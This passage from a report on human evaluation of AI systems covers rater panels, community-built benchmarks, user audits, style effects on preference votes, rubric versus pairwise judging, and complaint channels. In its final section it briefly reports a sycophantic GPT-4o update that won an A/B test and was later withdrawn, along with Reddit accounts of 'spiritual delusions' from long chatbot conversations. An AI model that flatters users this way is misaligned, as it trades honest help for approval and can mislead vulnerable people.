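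To remedy this, they asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used the technique to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so an evaluator can compare their choices directly. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so it is harder to tell whether two people disagree or saw different answers.

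PRISM's raters came up with their own questions, while Community Alignment gave its raters a wider choice of answers. Neither dataset can record that a rater wanted an answer no model wrote, and the answers a model writes to represent "diverse values" may leave out values that are rare in its training data.

### Who decides what the test is about

Even a perfectly representative panel of raters judges only the situations it encounters. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, and 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport. When participants judged which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner.

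Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge safety. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the result. If one conversation in 500 involved someone in danger, 24,000 comparisons would include about 48 such conversations. Twenty-eight models form 378 pairs, so most pairs would never be compared in one. Adding more raters from more groups wouldn't help much, because someone has to decide to include these situations in the test.

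Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, gave part of that decision to people in India. Their project, Samiksha, tests health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and it has three stages:

- Researchers interviewed five civil society groups that work on health with local communities. Four of the groups had already deployed a chatbot. The researchers turned the interviews into eight topics, such as maternal health and care of the elderly, plus a category for everything else.
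- Fifteen paid workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions that they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.
- Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged three models' answers. The criteria came from the civil society groups: clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and whether the answer was complete without being long-winded.

The questions differ from those in most medical benchmarks, which often come from exams and have one right answer. One woman had a Caesarean six years ago, and everyone tells her it is time for another child. She asks what difficulties a normal delivery might bring. In another household, the older women say that babies should be breastfed straight after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Someone else has dengue and has heard that papaya leaves help. A good answer to any of these has to deal with the family or the belief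 as well as the medical facts. The researchers therefore asked the workers whether each reply would be useful, instead of writing model answers.

The workers and the automated judges also favored different answers. The workers preferred those of Qwen3, whereas GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, preferred those of Sarvam-M. Across individual answers, the automated judges' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, but at 0.40 with each other. These results don't show that community involvement changed the ranking of the models, because the workers didn't also judge answers to a conventional set of questions.

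The final test left out some of what the communities contributed. The civil society groups wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, since people often omit them. But each model got only one reply, so it couldn't earn credit for asking and then using the answer. The workers also adapted 780 questions from the records of a real chatbot, but the researchers dropped them all because many made little sense outside the original conversation. The remaining questions were invented and tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The examples given to the workers also influenced what they wrote, and one about a snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

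The workers were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They could write about the trouble of cooking separately for elderly relatives, but the relatives' own questions are missing.

The civil society groups also disagreed with one another. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly too optimistic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers reportedly preferred short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. A single helpfulness score averages over these differences, so an evaluator would have to report results by audience to show them.

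### Letting a community write the criteria

An AI system's output can affect the people it depicts even if they don't use the system. An image generator that draws a blind person's cane as a walking stick misinforms sighted people about blind people's lives. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people how images of cultural artifacts should look. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, and the others came from the Indian states of Tamil Nadu (nine) and Kerala (eight).

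In hour-long workshops, participants discussed real photographs and AI-generated images of two objects from their own community. They said which images could represent the object to the public and why. The researchers turned these reasons into a rubric for each object, a list of five to ten yes-or-no criteria. Under its rubric, a guide cane must be long and straight, have white sections and a tip, and not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

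For comparison, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device that blind people read by touch, required a display for visual feedback. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. Its rubric for Kerala's kasavu saree was better and overlapped substantially with the community's.

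A researcher and GPT-4o then each applied the community rubrics to the same 50 new images of each object, made by five image generators.

| Object | Images that met every criterion, according to a researcher | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% |
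| Chundan vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% |

The figures are low partly because an image fails if it misses a single criterion. The guide cane has seven criteria. If images met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 48% (0.9⁷) would pass. But no image of the racing boat passed, and GPT-4o still accepted about one in six. Automated scoring would have missed many of the failures that the community had explained how to recognise.

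The rubrics contain participants' wishes as well as facts. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants wanted images to show the braille kind. An outside expert could have supplied the fact that both kinds exist, but not that participants wanted the braille one shown.

To keep the rubrics simple, the researchers left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Participants had given conflicting verdicts on a third of the workshop images. The rubrics cover what most people in a small group accepted, so a minority within the community may still find that an image with a perfect score misrepresents them.

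### What users find when they go looking

Experience reports usually start with failures that people came across by chance. In a user audit, people try to provoke failures, using what they know from their own lives. The case for these audits is based partly on earlier studies in which users found biases that experts had missed. In one of these studies, people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and found that the images mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users who looked sad, lonely or inactive.

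Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for this kind of audit and had 45 university students test the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students filed 164 reports, about three quarters of which involved comparing the results of different prompts. One student thought the images for "Pakistani people" looked fine until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were clearly better in quality. A person who receives a single image for their own use has nothing to compare it with, so ordinary experience reports may miss this kind of failure.

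Teenagers know things that most professional auditors don't. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions. A girl who crochets saw that the stitches in a generated garment weren't any recognisable kind. Another participant, who knew a lot about sharks, could tell from the body and tail that a shark was the wrong species. Others tried slang and jokes that had been popular for only a few weeks.

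Neither study had experts audit the same systems for the same length of time, so neither can show that experts would have missed these faults. The studies support the more modest conclusion that people find different faults depending on what they know, and that a developer's staff can't know about every hobby, neighbourhood and joke.

User audits also have gaps. The students attached 205 labels to their reports to show which groups a fault affected, and 69% of these labels were race or gender. More than half of the labels for the type of harm were for stereotyping. The website showed users which topics others had neglected, and this persuaded some to try them, but race and gender still dominated. Students who looked at more of the website's examples from earlier expert audits filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but many of these reports were close variations on the examples, so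 part of the audit repeated expert work.

A 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI changed what the teenagers looked for. The share of their prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48%, while the share that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%. They found proportionally more harmful bias and less misinformation. The second round was half as long as the first and there was no comparison group, so the lesson may not be the only cause. Still, an evaluator who teaches auditors about one kind of failure should expect them to find more of that kind and perhaps less of the rest.

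Checking reports can also remove unusual findings. Deng and colleagues asked 84 other people whether they could understand why each reporter saw a harm, and on average 80% could. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood the report and most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups that were poorly represented among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would discard the reports that the audit was meant to collect.

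Both groups of auditors were also narrow. The students attended one US university, and 14 of the 17 teenagers already had some experience with computing, robotics or AI tools, partly because the researchers recruited through after-school science programmes. They worked in sessions of an hour or two with systems that had no information about them. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that such tests can miss harms that develop as a system adapts to one person. In her example, a user at first likes getting recommendations for food from their own culture, but later feels that the system has reduced them to a stereotype. Cha presents no new data, but her argument fits the long ChatGPT conversations described earlier, in which no single reply looked alarming. A long-term user could report such a change, which would not appear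 in a forty-minute audit.

### The people neither method reaches

Surveys of users leave out people who never used the system. Samiksha has little evidence about such people, and all of it is second-hand. One civil society group said that few health workers used its chatbot because they would rather ask a colleague or search the web than open a special program. Better answers might not have changed that preference. Raters would have had no reason to mention it, and a feedback form inside the chatbot would have reached only the workers who opened the program.

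Rater studies have an advantage here, because a recruiter can invite people who don't use AI. But asking them which of two replies is better won't reveal why they don't use it. They may not trust the company, be unable to afford the data, or prefer to talk to a nurse. An evaluator has to ask about those reasons separately.

People who gave up are a more serious loss, since they know the system and had a reason to leave. Suppose 1,000 doctors try the note-writing software and 400 stop within three months. Of the 600 who stay, 540 (90%) are satisfied. Of the 400 who left, 80 (20%) were. A survey of current users gives 90%, but among everyone who tried the software the figure is

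(540 + 80) / 1,000 = 62%

If the hospital had surveyed all 1,000 at the start and only current users later, satisfaction would have appeared to rise from 62% to 90% even though neither the software nor anyone's opinion had changed.

Other people are affected by an AI system without knowing that one was involved. A patient may blame her doctor for listing the wrong tablet in her record, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications. However willing they are to report problems, these people can't report the AI system, and if they do complain, it is to someone who doesn't know that the complaint concerns one.

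### How to look for the gaps

An evaluator can start by naming the population that the claim is about and comparing the respondents with it. Chatbot Arena's mostly English prompts suit a claim about the site's visitors, but English's share of those prompts is nearly three times its share among the world's internet users. For a hospital's software, the right comparison is with all patients whose visits it recorded, including those who never log in to read their notes.

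A category can look well covered even when one person wrote most of its entries. Zahra and colleagues also examined SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 are about when a town was founded, and the researchers traced them to a single contributor. Evaluators should check reports the same way, by counting how many different people contributed for each group or topic and how many different things they described.

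A second check is whether new reports still reveal new failures. Qualitative researchers call the point at which they stop doing so saturation, and Hamna and colleagues continued their interviews until they judged that they had reached it. With a larger collection of reports, an evaluator can put a number on it. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard rule in statistics, gives the chance that the next report will describe a new kind of failure:

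chance of something new ≈ kinds of failure reported exactly once / total number of reports

If 200 reports describe 30 kinds of failure and 12 of these kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind is 12 / 200, or 6%. An evaluator who gets an estimate of 40% should keep collecting reports.

A low estimate of how often further reports will describe something new applies only to the people and situations that the earlier reports came from. After two hundred reports, doctors may have stopped describing anything new, but the first report from a patient could still describe something no doctor had mentioned. The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the reports, because fewer reports count as new when the categories are broad. It is therefore worth calculating the estimate separately for each group and starting again after a major update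 to the system.

The remaining check is to survey the doctors who stopped using the software. The hospital has a list of them, so it can phone a random sample. If it reaches 50 of the 400 and 10 say they were satisfied, the estimate for this group is 20%, give or take about 11 points. Because the group makes up 40% of everyone who tried the software, this adds an uncertainty of only about 4 points to the overall figure of 62%. The hospital would correct an error of 28 points by reaching 50 doctors, provided that most of the sample answers.

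The hospital can similarly reach patients who don't know that software wrote their notes. It knows which visits the software recorded, so it can send a random sample of those patients their notes and ask whether anything is wrong. Patients can recognise a tablet they no longer take without knowing what wrote the note. There is no such list of people who never started using a product, so evaluators have to look for them in clinics, workplaces and general population surveys, and ask how they do the task now and what put them off the product.

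## How do question, format and timing change the result?

A hospital that phones the doctors who stopped using its note-writing software has to decide what to ask them and when. It could ask which of two notes they prefer, have them score one note against a list of requirements, or ask what went wrong, and it could call on the day they stopped or three months later. The best way to find out how much one of these choices matters is to change only that choice and keep the people, the AI system and the tasks the same. Evaluators rarely manage this completely, so a difference in results often has two or three possible causes.

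### What goes with winning in a French arena

The French government runs a website called Compar:IA that works much like Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, covering 116 models. They reconstructed the text each visitor had seen when voting, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

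The Bradley-Terry model normally predicts a vote from the two models' scores alone. Zilinskas and colleagues added the differences in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ₁ × (difference in bold text) + γ₂ × (difference in length) + …

Each γ estimates how strongly a feature is associated with winning, after controlling for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. The table shows how the odds of winning change when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other.

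| Feature | Change in the odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Headings | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Lists | +1.7% (could be chance) |

Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so an answer doesn't score lower just for being long. An 11% increase in the odds is modest. Between two evenly matched models, it raises one model's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, a gain of about 18 Elo points.

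The estimates depend on which other features the formula includes. Bold text goes with 27.0% higher odds when it is the only style feature, 19.0% when the formula includes the other kinds of formatting, and 11.0% when it also includes length and language. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the formula has to split a shared association among these features, and the data can't show which split is right. Length mattered much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%).

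Raters do not always prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions, and found that length made no detectable difference. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Researchers checking the literature may want different things than visitors to a public website do, or extra length may stop helping once answers are long enough.

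Both analyses describe answers as they were. They can't show that adding bold text or removing a citation would have changed anyone's vote.

### Is style a bias or part of the quality?

Adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places; gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's own leaderboard, which uses a simpler adjustment and more recent votes, showed similar shifts in July 2026. Turning on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

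The votes can't show which ranking is better. Suppose a doctor prefers the note that puts a drug allergy in bold at the top. Her vote is the same whether she just likes how the note looks, in which case the formatting has biased her choice, or would otherwise have missed the allergy, in which case the formatting made the note better. Length raises the same problem. A note that includes the allergy is longer than one that leaves it out, so adjusting for length takes away some of the credit it earned for being complete.

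Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability tests that don't use votes. After adjusting for formatting, the ranking agreed slightly less with all seven, whereas one might expect it to agree more if the adjustment had mainly removed bias. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

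The differences from formatting could all be due to chance, and the Epoch comparison covered only 38 models and left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508. Capability tests don't measure whether an answer is easy to read, so even a clear result would have shown only which ranking follows capability more closely. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. They also propose an experiment that varies the formatting but not the content, to separate bias from quality.

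### Comparing answers or scoring them

A rater can score each answer with a rubric whose criteria carry points, instead of choosing between answers. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers use both methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting replies to the arguments in a court brief. For each task, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. A lawyer then either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three in pairs. The researchers checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

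| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the answer meant to be better came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Rubric scores varied, but they did not track the intended quality of the answers. Two answers from different intended quality levels received the same mark on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. This may be a fault of these particular rubrics, because their criteria were specific to each task, while the instructions to Claude varied general qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position.

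Length complicates the result, because the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, these two figures are enough to split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

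50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers was associated with length. If the answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs. Nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparing answers over scoring them would remain.

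This is stronger evidence about length than the French votes, because the researchers changed the answers. It still doesn't isolate length, since a longer rewrite may contain more useful analysis. The lawyers weren't simply choosing the longer text, or they would have recovered the original order almost perfectly. They also did about as well when the answers differed by fewer than 340 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 960 (65.7%).

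The time saved depends on the number of answers. Scoring n answers takes n judgements and comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, so both methods take three judgements for three answers. At the lawyers' median speeds, ten versions of a note would take about 86 minutes to compare in full and 47 minutes to score. Comparing every pair is faster for up to five versions and slower for six or more. An evaluator can avoid the extra time by comparing only some of the pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. But only the rubric records which criterion an answer failed, and a developer needs to know that to fix the problem.

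Which format people prefer also depends on the task. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 data scientists and engineers write criteria for an AI judge, which then either assessed outputs one at a time or compared them in pairs. The participants preferred single assessments when they wanted clarity and control over individual outputs, and comparisons when the criteria were subtle or subjective. They also found the AI judge's explanations more helpful with single assessments. The study looked at people supervising an AI judge, so it doesn't show which format human raters use more accurately.

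The participants kept changing their criteria as they worked, making them more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their verdicts too. An evaluator whose criteria change should judge the early outputs again under the final criteria, because otherwise the first and last scores measure different things.

### A preferred report that covered less

The best system on one criterion can lose on another. TREC is a long-running evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST. In one part of the 2026 round, AI systems wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with citations. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the team's entries that human assessors compared with other systems' reports. One entry, owa-glm5, used an open-weight model, and the other, sol-research-first, used a proprietary OpenAI model.

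| | owa-glm5 | sol-research-first |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, 17 topics: Bradley-Terry rating from human comparisons | 1212.8 | 1062.7 |
| Batch 1: required content covered | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Batch 2, 25 topics: Bradley-Terry rating from human comparisons | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Batch 2: required content covered | 60.5% | 70.2% |

In the first batch, the assessors clearly preferred the reports that covered less. The 150-point gap implies that owa-glm5 would beat sol-research-first about 70% of the time. On school safety, owa-glm5's report covered only a third of the required items but won 13 of 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first's report covered 83% and won 6 of 14.

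The assessors may have preferred the reports from owa-glm5 because they were easier to read. These reports were more readable on all 17 topics, with sentences averaging 22 words instead of 35. But the preference wasn't reliably stronger on topics where the difference in readability was larger, so something else, such as tone or structure, may have mattered more. The coverage score, which a language model assigned, doesn't measure readability, tone or structure.

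The order reversed in the second batch, where the assessors listed the important facts in the source documents before comparing the reports. Making the list could have shifted their attention from style to content. But the topics had also changed, and the difference in the second batch could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

On one of the new topics, about AI in hiring, owa-glm5 drafted a 922-word report, but its revision step replaced the draft with a single 21-word sentence. It lost all eight comparisons on that topic, and surely would have lost them under the first set of instructions too. To find out what effect listing the facts has, the organisers could ask half the assessors to list them and the other half to skip that step, on the same topics.

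### Five questions about the same medical answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) falls between a rater study and a survey of users. It used 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. Another 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models without knowing which system had written each answer. These physicians knew what a colleague would need from an answer, but they hadn't asked the question and had no patient waiting.

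For each pair, the same physician judged accuracy, usefulness for care, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The researchers reported a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence led on all five questions, but other models' results depended on the question. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, won about as often as it lost on accuracy (−1.5 points) but did clearly worse on usefulness (−13.7). OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6 when the researchers counted only "much better" verdicts.

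Asking specifically about accuracy didn't remove the association with length. GPT-5.5's win difference on accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter, which was usually the case, and +2.1 points when its answer was longer. The association isn't necessarily a bias, because shorter answers may have left out facts that the physicians considered necessary for accuracy.

The study also randomised how the answers were presented. About two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations.

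| Question and system | Win difference, text only | Win difference, with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −11.2 |
| Easier to verify, OpenEvidence | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| Easier to verify, Claude Opus 4.8 | −8.6 | −34.0 |

The changes in accuracy could be due to chance, but the changes in ease of verification are too large for that. Showing the citations probably caused them, because physicians were randomly assigned to see the citations or not. The physicians may have been responding to the citations themselves or to knowing which tool wrote the answer, which the citation style may have revealed.

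The text-only group had to say which answer was easier to verify, although they couldn't see either answer's references. They could use clues in the text, such as the name of a guideline, but the question was a poor fit for what they saw. Across the whole study, physicians' agreement on this question was barely better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other four questions).

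### Where the questions came from

The physicians also judged answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark. OpenEvidence still led on all five measures, but by less. Its win difference fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points for accuracy and from 30.9 to 18.8 for completeness. The intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. It may also have arisen because physicians bring OpenEvidence the kinds of question they expect it to answer well, a possibility that Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

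They contrast their findings with a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, also from 2026, in which general-purpose models did better than specialised medical tools. That study's questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system. In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. This is consistent with people choosing a tool to suit the question, but the studies also differ in other ways. Vishwanath and colleagues used 12 physicians from one institution, who scored each answer separately on a four-point scale. Giving both question sets to the same raters in the same format would show how much the source of the questions matters.

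Researchers also change real questions before using them in a test. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions and had a language model lightly reword the rest to protect privacy. The results therefore apply to a physician's opening question, and don't show how well a tool responds when the physician replies that the patient can't take the drug it suggested.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.8% responded. Those with an OpenEvidence account were almost twice as likely to respond as those without one. They also rated the tool more favourably, with a win difference on accuracy of 33.8 points, versus 22.6 among the others.

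### Asking for an opinion or applying a standard

An evaluator can ask raters for an opinion, by having them choose the note they would rather use, or ask them to apply a standard, by having them choose the note with fewer statements that the transcript doesn't support. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that careful methods can reduce accidental disagreement while preserving informative disagreement. To do this, an evaluator has to decide in advance which kind of disagreement counts as a mistake.

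Agreement between raters is a poor guide to which instruction is better. Suppose 60 doctors out of 100 prefer a short note and 40 prefer a full one. Two doctors chosen at random will agree with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

If the evaluator instead tells the doctors that the shorter note is always better, agreement rises to 100%, but nobody has changed their mind. The evaluator has just stopped recording that 40 doctors would like something else. A clear standard does help when the question has a correct answer, such as whether the patient said she had stopped taking a tablet, because disagreement then means that someone is wrong.

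Instructions can also change what people look for, as the fairness lesson seemed to do for the teenagers who tested AI systems. The legal and TREC evaluations show how easily instructions get mixed up with other choices. The lawyers' rubric told them what to reward, while the comparisons left that to them, so the study changed both the instructions and the format. Separating the two would take four groups of lawyers:

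- comparing answers by their own judgement
- comparing answers with the rubric in front of them
- scoring answers by their own judgement
- scoring answers with the rubric

Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons, which would supply the second of these.

### When and how to ask for a report

The timing of a question determines what people know when they answer it. On Compar:IA, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. The figures for varied vocabulary were much closer, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Visitors may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model responds to corrections. But visitors chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may also have involved different tasks or more patient people.

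Waiting to collect experience reports gives consequences time to appear but also gives people time to forget. Suppose the note-writing software puts the wrong medicine in 100 of a clinic's notes in March. Doctors correct 40 of these errors before signing. Patients and pharmacists tell the doctors about another 30 by the end of April, and nobody ever discovers the remaining 30. Asking the doctors after each visit could yield at most 40 reports. Asking them at the end of April could yield 70 if they remember everything, but only 50 if they have forgotten half of the errors they corrected. Asking at both times could yield all 70.

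Asking later can also produce less favourable results, as it did for the warmer chatbots in the month-long trial described earlier. But participants in that trial answered questions about engagement after each conversation and about emotional health at the end, so the delay alone doesn't explain the difference.

The wording of the question affects which problems people mention. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors have found a wrong medicine in a note. If the hospital asks an open question, such as "What problems have you had?", perhaps 12 mention it, because the others think first of how slowly the software loads. If the hospital offers a list of problems to tick, 28 of the 30 may tick "wrong medicine", along with 5 doctors who are really thinking of a misspelt name. The open question gives a figure of 12% and the list gives 33%, but the true figure is 30%. The list is more accurate here, but doctors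 can't use it to report a problem that its author didn't think of.

It therefore makes sense to ask the open question before showing the list, so that the list doesn't influence the answers. Even one example can steer people, as the snakebite question did in the Indian health project. Open answers also need sorting, and the sorting rule affects the total, as it did in Anthropic's interviews.

Inviting people to report can bring in many who wouldn't have volunteered. The hospital system that studied AI scribes heard from about five times as many physicians through its survey as through the comment box in one scribe. The survey and the comment box covered different products and asked for different things, so the invitation is only one possible reason for the gap. An invitation also doesn't guarantee a representative group, as the 1.8% response to OpenEvidence's emails shows. Spontaneous reports,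 however, can arrive on the day something goes wrong, without waiting for the next survey.

A hospital with 300 doctors could measure these effects in its own survey by randomly assigning 75 doctors to each combination of timing (after a visit or at the end of the month) and wording (an open question or a list). Large differences between the groups would be due to how the hospital asked.

### What an evaluation should disclose

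- The exact wording of the question, the instructions and any examples, including whether people were to give their own opinion or apply a standard.
- What people could see when they answered, such as formatting, citations, a transcript or the name of the system.
- The possible answers, and how the analysis counted ties and slight preferences.
- Where the tasks came from, and which ones the evaluator removed or reworded.
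- How many people the evaluator invited, how many answered, whether they already used the system, and who paid them.
- How long after using the system people answered, and whether anyone had prompted them.
- Results for each criterion separately, both before and after any adjustment for style.

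## What happens to the answers, and how can the methods be combined?

The answers lead to a change only if they reach someone who can find out what went wrong, has the power to fix it and wants to. A hospital could fully disclose how it surveyed its doctors and still leave the wrong tablets listed in its notes. Whether the answers reach such a person depends largely on who runs the evaluation.

### Developer, customer or outside body

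Dai, Raji and colleagues make this point about ongoing reporting systems, which a developer, a customer or an outside body can run. The table applies their comparison to the medical-notes example.

| Who runs it | What it can see | Why its results might be doubted | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company | Every change to the software, and how customers use it | It sells the product and can keep bad results private | Fix or withdraw the software |
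| The hospital | Recordings, signed notes, prescriptions and complaints | It chose the product and may not want to admit a mistake | Change how staff use the software, press the company for a fix, or end the contract |
| A patients' charity | Little beyond what people send it | It may depend on a funder, or on publicity | Go to the press or to court |

The same differences affect preference judgements. A company that hires raters chooses the requests and instructions, and decides which results to publish. OpenAI, for example, has never released the results of the A/B test that favoured its sycophantic GPT-4o update, though only OpenAI could withdraw the update.

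Outside bodies also have trouble staying in business. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that foundations pay for many outside audits and that many auditors eventually close. UberCheats, a browser extension that had won praise, no longer exists. This is a particular problem for a reporting system, which should run for as long as the product does.

### What followed from three collections of reports

Reports may also have more effect when someone analyses them together. Dai, Raji and colleagues compare several cases, and this table lists the outcomes as they describe them.

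| | US consumer finance complaints | RegretsReporter | FairFare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people contributed | Complaints about banks and other financial companies | Data on the videos YouTube recommended to them, including ones they regretted watching | Data on rideshare drivers' pay |
| Did the organisers combine the reports? | No, although academic researchers later did | Yes | Yes |
| What followed | Companies answered individual complaints | YouTube responded in public, but never said whether it had changed its algorithm | Drivers used the figures to organise, and the figures influenced legislation |

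Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because a regulator can use complaints to decide which companies to inspect without announcing it.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran RegretsReporter in 2020 and 2021. The project found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. One person's list of bad recommendations could not have shown either pattern. Similarly, drivers suspected they were underpaid, and FairFare produced an average that others could check.

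Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that this kind of wider action requires combining reports, though that may not be enough. The cases fit that view but differ in other ways. FairFare served labour organisers, who already had a use for the figures, whereas Mozilla had no power over YouTube. Both projects also set out to measure particular things, which is easier than finding patterns in complaints on any subject.

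The GPT-4o withdrawal looks like a counterexample, because nobody had formally combined the complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues reply that likes and reposts did something similar, by showing how many people recognised the problem. They contrast this with the stories of "spiritual delusions" on Reddit, which remained separate and led to no comparable action. But they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix, since OpenAI couldn't remove them by restoring an earlier version of the model. And if any wave of complaints counts as combining reports, it is hard to imagine a case that would disprove the suggestion.

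### The right to complain under the EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act's rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with the law. Affected people can therefore complain even if they don't use the system themselves and the company or hospital that does has no complaint form. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, which mainly helps employees. Both articles apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

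The authority must take complaints into account in its monitoring, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the person to a remedy or require the authority to look for patterns across complaints about one product. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and a harmful mistake isn't necessarily a breach. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so people can't yet base complaints on those duties.

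### Consultation that changes nothing

An organisation can also invite people's views, record them carefully and carry on as before. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the way public agencies keep records makes this likely. An agency decides in advance what it will write down, such as the number of meetings or people's concerns about data security. An objection that the system shouldn't exist fits none of these headings. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when every official means well.

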